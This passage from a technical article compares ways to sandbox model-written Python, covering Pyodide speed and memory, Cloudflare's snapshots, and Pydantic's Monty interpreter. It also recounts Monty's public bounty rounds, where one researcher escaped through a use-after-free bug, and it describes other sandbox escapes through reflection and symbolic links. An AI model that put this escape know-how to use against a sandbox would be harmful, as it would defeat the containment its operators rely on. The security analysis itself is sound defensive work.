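This assumes that every command takes the same time, which wasn't true even in the test, because the tenth command included a rerun of the previous nine. If an agent ran 185 commands in one session and each reran all the earlier ones, the sandbox would execute more than 17,000. The 185 commands make more sense as 18 or 19 short sessions on one warm interpreter. But those sessions would share an interpreter, which in MCP Run Python let one user's code interfere with another's.

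The calculation also depends on Wasmtime starting CPython afresh for each command. Those ten starts probably account for most of the 180 ms, since ten ordinary Python processes running the same commands also took about 180 ms. If a developer kept the interpreter running, as Willison does with MicroPython, Wasmtime's time per command could fall below Pyodide's, and Pyodide's total time would then stay higher however many commands were run.

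Neither start-up time matters much for heavier work. If a script spends a minute fitting a model, the sandbox's execution speed matters more, but Pydantic's tiny commands don't measure it.

### Pure-Python loops

CPython translates a script into bytecode, a series of simple instructions, and a loop written in C carries them out one at a time. In Pyodide, that loop is compiled to Wasm, which the browser then compiles to machine code. The browser doesn't compile the model's script, which still runs one bytecode instruction at a time, so if the interpreter runs slower in Wasm, all of the script's Python code does too.

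*WebTigerPython* (2024) measured execution speed by calculating the Mandelbrot set, a fractal, with a short formula repeated two million times. On an AMD Threadripper 7960X, ordinary CPython took 0.14 seconds and Pyodide in a web worker took 0.38 seconds, about 2.7 times as long. The test isolates the speed of a plain Python loop, but Pyodide has since adopted two newer Python versions, so the ratio may have changed.

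The design around the interpreter can also greatly affect speed. In the same test, PyodideU, an educational version that runs on the page's main thread, took 107 seconds. To keep the page responsive, it repeatedly interrupts the program by raising an exception that captures the program's state, then resumes it, which Pyodide doesn't need to do in a worker. According to Chatham, even checking for a stop request is slow enough in Pyodide that CPython looks at the shared buffer only once in every 50 opportunities.

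The Pyodide developers' older estimate that Python runs three to five times slower in Pyodide than natively still appears in recent work, including *Pluot*. It is best treated as historical, because a single range can't describe both a Python loop and a call to NumPy, which spends most of its time in compiled code.

### NumPy and other compiled packages

When a script adds two large NumPy arrays, Python gives one instruction and compiled C code does the rest. In Pyodide, that C code runs as Wasm. Menon and Adhyapak ran the same image analysis in the browser and in native Python on their M1 Max, using NumPy, SciPy, scikit-image and OpenCV:

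| Task | Native Python | Pyodide 0.27.7 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring contrast and heart motion | 0.16–0.40 s | 0.45–2.17 s | 3 to 5 times |
| Finding the centre lines of blood vessels | 0.42–0.46 s | 3.33–5.96 s | 8 to 14 times |

These ratios are upper limits, because the browser tab was in the background and browsers give hidden pages less processor time. In the same study, decoding a short video took 0.65 seconds with the tab visible and 2.4 seconds with it hidden. If the analysis slowed down as much, the true ratios could be far smaller. The results were bit-for-bit identical to the native ones when both versions received the same images.

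Native NumPy can also spread some operations, such as multiplying large matrices, over several processor cores, but NumPy in Pyodide uses only one (Hidaka and Harada, 2025, *WgPy*). The paper's WgPy library sends array calculations to the computer's graphics processor through the browser. On a Windows PC with an NVIDIA RTX 4070, it multiplied two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices 340 times as fast as the main processor did. The gain was minor when a calculation consisted of many small steps, because each call to the graphics processor adds overhead. Code also has to use WgPy's arrays instead of NumPy's, so an agent's ordinary pandas script wouldn't benefit.

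The engine that runs the Wasm also affects speed. *Performance of WebAssembly runtimes in 2026* (2026) compiled libsodium, a cryptography library written in C, and ran it in several engines on an AMD Ryzen AI 9 HX 470. In Wasmtime 46 the library took 2.41 times as long as native code, and in Node.js 26 it took 7.95 times as long. When the build used newer arithmetic instructions, Wasmtime's ratio fell to 1.46. Cryptography relies on unusually large numbers, so these ratios don't predict how fast Python will run, but they do show that Pyodide's speed in Node.js is a poor guide to CPython's speed in Wasmtime.

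*Bringing Managed Language Support to WebAssembly with External Library Linking* (2026) compared Python running inside WasmEdge, a standalone runtime, with a system that sends the work to native Python. On average, native Python was 449 times as fast with a Markdown library and 689 times as fast with a library that checks JSON data. The paper attributes the gap to running one runtime inside another. That doesn't fully explain it, because Pyodide also runs an interpreter inside a Wasm engine but was under three times slower than native Python in the Mandelbrot test.

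One possible explanation is that WasmEdge was interpreting the module instead of compiling it. The libsodium benchmark first ran WasmEdge 0.17.0 as an interpreter by accident and got extremely slow results, but with different settings WasmEdge took only 1.74 times as long as native code. Developers should check whether a runtime is compiling the module before rejecting it as too slow.

### Copying data in and out

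An application has to copy a JavaScript array into linear memory before Wasm code can use it. *Making NumPy-ts as fast as native* (dupontcyborg, 2026) describes how this copying slowed a NumPy-like library for JavaScript. Moving the slow calculations into Wasm cut the library's running time from about 15 times NumPy's to about twice. Most of the remaining gap came from copying arrays into Wasm memory before each operation and copying the results out again. Keeping the arrays in Wasm memory avoided this copying.

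A NumPy array or pandas table in Pyodide is already in WebAssembly's linear memory, so programs don't normally copy it at every step. But if an application keeps the data in JavaScript and sends it to Python for each command, it copies the data every time. With a 100 MB table and ten commands, that would be a gigabyte. It is better to pass the file in once, keep the table in Python between commands and return only the result, such as a ranking or chart.

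### Starting interpreters before users need them

An application with a warm pool starts interpreters in advance and uses each for one session. It has to start replacements as fast as sessions arrive. If two sessions arrive every second and each interpreter takes 2.7 seconds to start, five or six will be starting at any moment. The pool needs at least that many, plus some spares for busy periods.

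The pool removes the wait, but Pyodide still has to be started for each session. If most of those 2.7 seconds are processor time, starting two sessions a second could occupy about five processor cores. CPython in Wasmtime starts in 16 ms, so it hardly needs a pool, and starting it at the same rate would use about 3% of one core.

An application with few users does not need a pool if it starts the interpreter while the model is still writing. *Executing as You Generate* (2026) reports that the short scripts most code interpreters run take longer to write than to run. If the application starts Pyodide when it sends the user's question to the model, and the model takes five seconds to answer, the interpreter should be ready in time. Starting it is wasted work whenever the model answers without writing code.

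The paper's own system, EAGER, runs the first statements of a script while the model is still writing the later ones. In 46 of 990 tasks the environment was abnormally slow to start, and the results exclude those tasks. So slow starts aren't unique to WebAssembly, and average times can hide them.

### Restoring Pyodide from a snapshot

Python Workers, Cloudflare's Pyodide service, does the slow start-up work when a customer deploys a program, according to Cloudflare's *How Python Workers work*. The service starts Pyodide, runs the program's top-level code, including its imports, and saves a copy of the interpreter's linear memory. When it later needs a new instance, it loads the copy instead of starting Python again.

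Cloudflare's *Python cold start improvements* (2025) reports that a program importing three common packages starts in an average of 1,027 ms with a snapshot, compared with about 10 seconds without one. On the same test, Amazon's Lambda took 2,502 ms and Google's Cloud Run took 3,069 ms. Cloudflare competes with both services, and the Lambda figure doesn't use Amazon's own snapshot feature. The tenfold improvement is more informative because both measurements are of Cloudflare's own service.

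Linear memory is easy to copy, but Cloudflare's *Python Workers redux* describes two tables that the copy leaves out because the Wasm engine keeps them elsewhere. One lists the functions that compiled code can call indirectly. This table changes whenever Pyodide loads a package such as NumPy, so Cloudflare records the order in which packages load and repeats it when restoring the copy. Cloudflare also had to modify the memory allocator to put each package's data back at the same address.

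The other table holds the JavaScript objects that Python refers to. Cloudflare can restore an object only if Python could reach it by following named properties from JavaScript's global scope, as with `fetch`. If the program holds any other JavaScript object when Cloudflare takes the snapshot, the deployment fails.

Cloudflare also has to stop instances restored from the same snapshot from producing the same sequence of random numbers. It blocks Python's random number generators while it prepares the snapshot and gives them a new seed after each restore. It can't replace the seed Python uses to arrange dictionaries and sets internally, so every instance of a program shares that seed.

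Pydantic, however, says that a running Pyodide "has no serialised form". It means saving a program partway through, for instance while it waits for a reply from a tool, whereas Cloudflare saves the interpreter after the imports have finished, when no Python function is running. In a program paused partway through, some of the state is on the Wasm engine's own call stack, which isn't in linear memory, and Python may hold a JavaScript promise that Cloudflare's method couldn't restore. Pydantic is right about paused programs, which Monty was designed to save, but its table could make readers think that snapshots can't help Pyodide at all.

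For an agent, the useful time to take a memory snapshot is after importing pandas and Matplotlib but before running any model-written code. Each session could then start from the same clean copy, which would be quicker than importing the packages again and safer than reusing an interpreter from an earlier session. A developer who wants to do this outside Cloudflare has to solve the same problems with tables and random seeds.

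Cloudflare also starts fewer instances by sending requests to ones that are already running. That works when every request runs the customer's own program, but reusing instances for model-written code would run different users' programs in the same interpreter.

A snapshot is most useful if it already contains the packages the next script will import. *Readie* (2026) presents a system that learns which few snapshots to keep within a storage limit. The system is for agent sandboxes in general, not specifically WebAssembly, and it prepared sandboxes 6.3 times as fast as using a single large image containing many packages.

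### How much memory an interpreter can use

Pyodide uses 32-bit memory addresses, so it can use at most 2^32 bytes, or 4 GB, of memory. *Up to 4GB of memory in WebAssembly*, from the developers of Chrome's V8 JavaScript engine, explains that Chrome and Emscripten previously limited memory to 2 GB. xlwings still lists Pyodide's limit as 2 GB, but Chatham reached the full 4 GB in a test that repeatedly copied an image.

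The 2 GB figure is still a good guide to the largest single array. A Wasmtime developer explains in a Bytecode Alliance discussion that languages compiled to Wasm typically can't allocate more than 2 GB in one piece, even when the total can reach 4 GB. A 2 GB array can hold about 268 million 64-bit floating-point numbers.

A real analysis reaches the limit sooner because it makes copies. A table with 20 columns of numbers and ten million rows takes 1.6 GB. Sorting it may create a second table of the same size, which leaves less than 1 GB for Python, the packages and everything else. Pyodide's in-memory file system also holds the uploaded file, but in JavaScript memory, which doesn't count towards the 4 GB.

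Browsers reserve 4 GB of addresses for each interpreter, not 4 GB of physical memory, according to *Is Memory64 actually worth using?* (2025), from the team behind SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. Addresses are plentiful on a 64-bit computer, and the operating system provides physical memory only for the addresses a program uses. A monitoring tool that counts reserved addresses can therefore greatly overstate how much memory a small Pyodide session uses.

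A Wasm module can enlarge its linear memory but can't shrink it. If a script loads a 2 GB table and then deletes it, Python can reuse the space, but the memory generally stays allocated to the interpreter. This is another reason to discard an interpreter after each session instead of returning it to the pool.

Memory alone is a weak reason to choose WebAssembly over containers. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that each of its containers used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak, so 512 of them needed about 100 GB. Pyodide used 57 MB at best in Chatham's image test, and running it on a server would take additional memory for Deno. Monty uses much less, about 2 MB per worker process before it runs any code.

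## Monty, an interpreter written for model-written code

Around the time it archived MCP Run Python, Pydantic announced Monty, a Python interpreter written in Rust, a language whose compiler prevents most memory errors. Pydantic wrote it from scratch instead of adapting CPython. Monty reads Python source with the parser from Ruff, a code-checking tool, translates it into its own bytecode and executes that. It normally runs as a native program but also compiles to WebAssembly. Pydantic (2026) released version 1.7.0 on 24 November and labels it ready for production.

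### Leaving features out instead of blocking them

Monty starts with no access to anything, and the developer adds each ability the code needs. Pydantic argues that developers usually approach sandboxing backwards. They start with a complete system, such as a container, and restrict its network, files and system calls until it seems safe enough. If they forget one restriction, they leave the code a way to escape.

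The escapes from Pyodide support this argument. n8n replaced Python's usual function for running shell commands, but the compiled function beneath it was still in the binary. Reflection can also recover a blocked module in CPython. Monty has no such code to recover. Pydantic's *Security Model* explains that the interpreter has no foreign-function interface and no operations of its own for opening files, using the network or starting programs.

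By default, code running in Monty can read the clock and gets random numbers seeded by the operating system. A developer can freeze the clock or fix the seed. Freezing the clock stops the code from measuring how long operations take, which some side-channel attacks depend on.

### A program that calls a function it doesn't define

In the earlier exchange-rate example, a JavaScript function checked the currency before fetching a rate. With Monty, the developer can write that function in ordinary Python:

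```python
from pydantic_monty import Monty

def exchange_rate(currency):
    if currency not in {"EUR", "GBP", "JPY"}:
        raise ValueError("Unsupported currency")
    return fetch_rate(currency)  # the application's own function

model_code = """
rate = exchange_rate("EUR")
4200 * rate
"""

with Monty() as pool:
    with pool.checkout() as session:
        total = session.feed_run(
            model_code, external_lookup={"exchange_rate": exchange_rate}
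        )
```

`Monty()` creates a pool of worker processes, and `checkout()` reserves one for this session. The worker compiles the model's two lines and starts running them. When it reaches `exchange_rate`, it finds no definition, so it pauses and sends the application the function's name and the argument `"EUR"`.

The application looks up the name in `external_lookup` and finds the developer's function. The function runs in the application's own process, where it can use the network and any passwords it needs. If the rate is 1.25, the application sends that number back to the worker. Monty stores it in `rate`, runs the second line and returns 5250.0.

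The model's code never receives the function itself. In Pyodide, it would receive a proxy for a JavaScript object, with links to other objects. A developer can give Monty code access to a host object but has to list the attributes and methods the code may use. In Pydantic's example, the code may call a bank account's `withdraw` method but not its `close` method.

Files work similarly. If the model's code calls `open()`, the interpreter pauses and a separate component on the host handles the request, if the developer has made a directory available. That component opens the directory once and performs every operation relative to it, so a symbolic link shouldn't lead outside it. Faulty handling of symbolic links caused two of the Wasmtime escapes.

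Like Wasmtime, Monty can't make a careless host function safe, so Pydantic advises developers to check arguments as they would any other untrusted input.

### Saving a paused program

Suppose that the model's code calculates a client's sales total and then calls `send_email`, which needs a manager's approval. The manager may not answer until the next day. Keeping the worker open all night would waste memory, and a restart would lose the program. The application can save it instead:

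```python
snapshot = session.feed_start(model_code)  # stops at send_email
saved = snapshot.dump()

# The next day, in a new session
snapshot = session.load_snapshot(saved)
snapshot.resume({"return_value": "sent"})
```

The `dump()` method saves the interpreter's state as bytes, including the variables, the functions and the point where the program stopped. Once the manager approves, the application sends the email, loads the bytes into a new worker and resumes the program as though `send_email` had just returned. If the manager refuses, the application can resume the program with an error. The code before the pause doesn't run again, so earlier tool calls aren't repeated.

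Pydantic's *Snapshots* explains that this works because the interpreter holds no open files, network connections or threads that another machine would have to recreate. Pydantic says a snapshot is under 10 kilobytes, compared with gigabytes for a small virtual machine. That figure fits a short program with a few variables, but a program that had loaded a 5 MB spreadsheet would have to save that data too. `dump()` fails if the result exceeds 256 MiB.

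When an application restores a program from a snapshot, it has to supply directories again, and the program loses its connection to any host objects it was using. An older version of Monty may also reject a snapshot made by a newer one.

Monty doesn't check who created a snapshot, and Pydantic warns that an altered one can crash the worker, run forever or return wrong results. An altered snapshot can also request calls to host functions. An application that stores snapshots in a place other people can write to should sign them and check the signature before loading them.

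### Limits on memory and time

Because Monty's developers wrote the interpreter, they could build limits into it. If the code tries to create a string of a trillion characters, Monty can estimate the size and raise a `MemoryError` before allocating anything. But the limits have gaps, which Pydantic's *Resource Limits* describes in detail:

| What Monty limits | Default | What the limit misses |
|---|---|---|
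| Memory | No limit | Thread stacks and some other memory that the process uses |
| Execution time for each piece of code | No limit | Compiling the code, and time spent waiting for the host |
| Depth of nested function calls | 1,000 | Code can catch the error and continue |
| Requests to the host in each session | 1,000 | How long the host takes to answer |

Pydantic originally described strict resource limits as part of Monty's default setup. In the current version, the first two limits apply only if the developer sets them.

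Monty checks the time only at certain points, so a long built-in operation can run past the time limit. The application then ends the worker process, by default one second after the limit. The developer can also set a deadline for each response from the worker. In the Python package, this deadline is off by default for local workers.

The time limit restarts with each new piece of code. With a one-second limit, an agent that runs 100 pieces in one session could use 100 seconds. A developer who wants to limit the whole session has to make the application add up the time.

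When code exceeds the memory or time limit, Monty stops it partway through an operation and may leave the interpreter's memory in an inconsistent state. The pool keeps the session open anyway, and the next piece of code may appear to work. Pydantic tells developers to end the session themselves.

For *pydantic-monty investigation*, Willison (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, examine the release available on 22 May. The limits on time, memory, allocations and recursion all appeared to work as described. Since then, according to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, Monty has moved to a separate process and changed how it measures memory, so Willison's results don't cover the current design.

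### What the model has to do without

Monty supports functions, loops, comprehensions, `try` statements, pattern matching and asynchronous code. It has grown quickly. It didn't support classes when Willison tried it in February (*Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, 2026).

Monty now supports classes, with restrictions. According to Pydantic's *Limitations*, a program can't define its own exception types or use decorators such as `@property` on methods. The standard library includes `json`, `csv`, `re`, `datetime` and `statistics`, though usually only parts of each. Many other modules are missing, including `enum`, `logging` and `urllib`.

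The larger loss is third-party packages, which Monty can't install. Pydantic said at the start that it would probably never support them.

Willison thinks the small subset is acceptable for this use because models are very good at reading an error message and trying another approach. Monty helps by rejecting unsupported syntax before any code runs. If the model uses an unsupported decorator on line 30, Monty rejects the program before the call to `send_email` on line 5 runs, so the model can safely rewrite the program and run it again.

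A missing library function is harder to catch, because the error may appear only when the program reaches the line that uses it. Monty includes an optional type checker that can find many of these mistakes before the program runs. The first check uses about 7 MiB of memory, which matters if the session's memory limit is small.

Monty can also run code incorrectly without raising an error, so the model doesn't know to rewrite it. In ordinary Python, a class can define `__bool__` to decide whether its objects count as true or false. Monty ignores this method and treats every such object as true. For example, if the model writes a class for a customer's unpaid invoices and defines `__bool__` to return false when there are none, `if unpaid:` will still be true for every customer. The program could then send payment reminders to people who owe nothing.

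### Calling tools and analysing data

Monty suits programs that call several tools and do a little work with the results. Pydantic tested this with an agent that compared the weather in London and Paris. With ordinary tool calling, the model looked up both cities' coordinates, then their temperatures, then descriptions of the weather, and then wrote its answer. This took four requests to the model and 12.2 seconds. With Monty, the model wrote one script that made all the calls, and the task took two requests and 9.1 seconds.

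Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes*, the page for a hosted version of Monty, reports a much larger test from October 2026. In 5,276 runs across five applications, eight models used the same tools either through ordinary tool calls or by writing code for Monty. On long tasks, writing code raised GPT-6 Luna's success rate from 14% to 58% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 83% to 100%. One model succeeded every time with both methods. All eight used fewer tokens, the units of text that models process, when they wrote code.

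These results show that models can do a lot within Monty's subset. But Pydantic compared writing code with calling tools one at a time and didn't run the same tasks in full Python, so the test doesn't show how often the missing features lead to a worse answer.

Data analysis is a harder case. The spreadsheet agent can still total sales by region without pandas, as it can with CPython in Wasmtime. But it can't import Matplotlib to draw the chart, and no short rewrite can replace the library.

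The hosted version has tighter limits. Its standard plans allow 50 milliseconds of processor time per run and 20 MiB of memory per session. Code that loaded a million-row spreadsheet all at once would have about 21 bytes per row, and many rows would need more than that for their text alone.

A developer can let Monty code use a library through host functions. Pydantic did this with Beautiful Soup, a package for extracting data from web pages, so that an agent could collect prices. But the library then runs outside the sandbox. If pandas were made available this way, it would read a malicious spreadsheet in the application's own process, rather than inside WebAssembly as it does in Pyodide. A host function that draws a bar chart from a list of numbers exposes little, but one that accepted any pandas expression the model wrote would move much of the untrusted code back to the host.

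Pydantic recommends a container or virtual machine for agents that install packages or run build tools. In its July article, *Logfire sandboxes*, the company also announced plans to offer full CPython sandboxes from the cloud company Modal alongside Monty. The article's example imports NumPy.

### The public bounties

Pydantic has invited people to attack Monty in three rounds. In the first two, contestants sent Python to a public server and tried to read a secret from a file or an environment variable.

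| Round | Dates in 2026 | Top prize | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Opened 20 April | $5,000 | A researcher found the secret within 48 hours |
| Two | Opened 30 May, ended by August | $10,000 | No escape and no prize paid |
| Three | August | Up to $20,000 | Pydantic doesn't appear to have published a result |

Owen Kwan of the security company Veria Labs won the first round. He exploited a use-after-free error, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, to run his own code on the server and read the environment variable. Rust normally prevents this kind of error, but in sections marked `unsafe`, developers must guarantee some of the safety rules themselves, and one such guarantee in Monty was wrong. Pydantic fixed the flaw in version 0.0.16 and reviewed the other unsafe sections.

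Stanislav Fort of AISLE received $300 for finding a weakness in the contest's imitation file system. Someone had written to a fake secret file, which other contestants then read and mistook for the real one. The Monty developer who set up the file system wrote in the Pydantic announcement that he had misused his own interface because it was so badly designed. Other developers could easily make similar mistakes when they connect Monty to their applications.

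Pydantic called it a testament to Monty's design that over a million attacks revealed only one vulnerability. The server received almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 internet addresses, but those numbers are weak evidence of the quality of the attempts. A researcher motivated by $5,000 took over the server in less than two days. An attacker who expects to find a company's customer database behind the sandbox has a stronger incentive.

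Round two is better evidence because it lasted longer, had twice the prize money and took place after Pydantic had publicly explained the first flaw. Hugging Face and the software company Prefect, which both use Monty, helped pay for the prize. Contestants reported crashes and ways around some resource limits, but no one escaped the sandbox.

For round three, Pydantic moved Monty behind a new server that gave each connection its own worker. According to Pydantic's *Hack Monty*, the server limited memory and time but had no second sandbox behind Monty. Pydantic offered to pay anyone who crashed the server or reached files outside a shared directory. The company released version 1 after the round, as planned, but the release doesn't show whether anyone escaped. By November, Pydantic had said only that the round ran through August. The company now runs a continuous bounty programme.

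### When the interpreter is the only boundary

Monty gives an attacker much less to exploit than Pyodide does. In the seven products that Tokarev and Pearl tested, Python code escaped by using features that worked as designed. Kwan had to exploit a bug in Monty's implementation, which Pydantic could patch.

Such an error has worse consequences in Monty, though, than in CPython running under Wasmtime, where WebAssembly still contains the code. When Monty runs natively, its interpreter is the only security boundary, and it has been in public use for less than a year. Pydantic is still adding features, and attackers have had little time to examine the new code.

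In May, Monty ran inside the application's process. Prefect, which helped sponsor round two, explained in the Pydantic announcement that in that setup "a sandbox escape is a host compromise". The separate worker process improves on this. If the worker crashes, the application continues and starts another one. Pydantic also starts each worker with almost no environment variables, so escaped code won't find the application's passwords there. The application treats every message from a worker as untrusted.

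According to the Python package's description, "your process is never at risk". That is reasonable for crashes but too strong if an attacker takes control of the worker. A child process normally has the same file and network access as the program that started it, and Monty adds no operating-system restrictions. Escaped code might therefore read the application's password file.

By default, the pool also reuses each worker for 1,000 sessions, so an attacker who takes over a worker could see other users' data until the pool replaces it. Pydantic advises setting this limit to 1 when users don't trust each other.

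Pydantic sells a commercial version that runs the same workers in a container on a separate server, which adds operating-system isolation. Code that escapes from Monty then reaches that server instead of the machine that runs the agent. Developers who use the free version can get similar protection by putting the workers in their own container, with no passwords and little network access. Many of them chose Monty to avoid operating a container, but they could reuse this one for many sessions instead of starting one for each.

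The same connection can lead to a remote worker that runs ordinary CPython instead of Monty. That worker relies entirely on its container for protection, so a developer has to know which interpreter is running.

### Running Monty inside WebAssembly

WebAssembly can provide the second boundary instead. In February, Willison used Claude Code to compile Monty in two forms. One is a standalone module that a web page can call from JavaScript. The other is a wheel for Pyodide, which lets Python in Pyodide run untrusted code in Monty. He called the result a "sandbox-in-a-sandbox".

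The standalone module is safer than the Pyodide version. If hostile code exploited a memory error like the one in round one, it could only damage the module's own linear memory and call the few functions the host had supplied. In the Pyodide version, Monty shares its memory with CPython, so the same error could give an attacker control of Pyodide and its bridge to JavaScript.

Pydantic now provides its own WebAssembly build of Monty for browsers and Node.js, which runs in a background thread that the application can stop if the code hangs. But a JavaScript engine crash or a shortage of memory can still bring down the whole application, so Pydantic considers a separate process better isolation. That is true for crashes, but WebAssembly may protect the host better against an attacker who exploits a memory error, because a Wasm module, unlike a native worker process, has no access to the operating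 system.

Fugue Labs' *monty-go* lets Go applications run Monty in wazero, a WebAssembly runtime, without JavaScript. Pydantic's Python package runs local sessions only in native worker processes, so a developer who wants to run Monty in WebAssembly from a Python application has to set that up separately.
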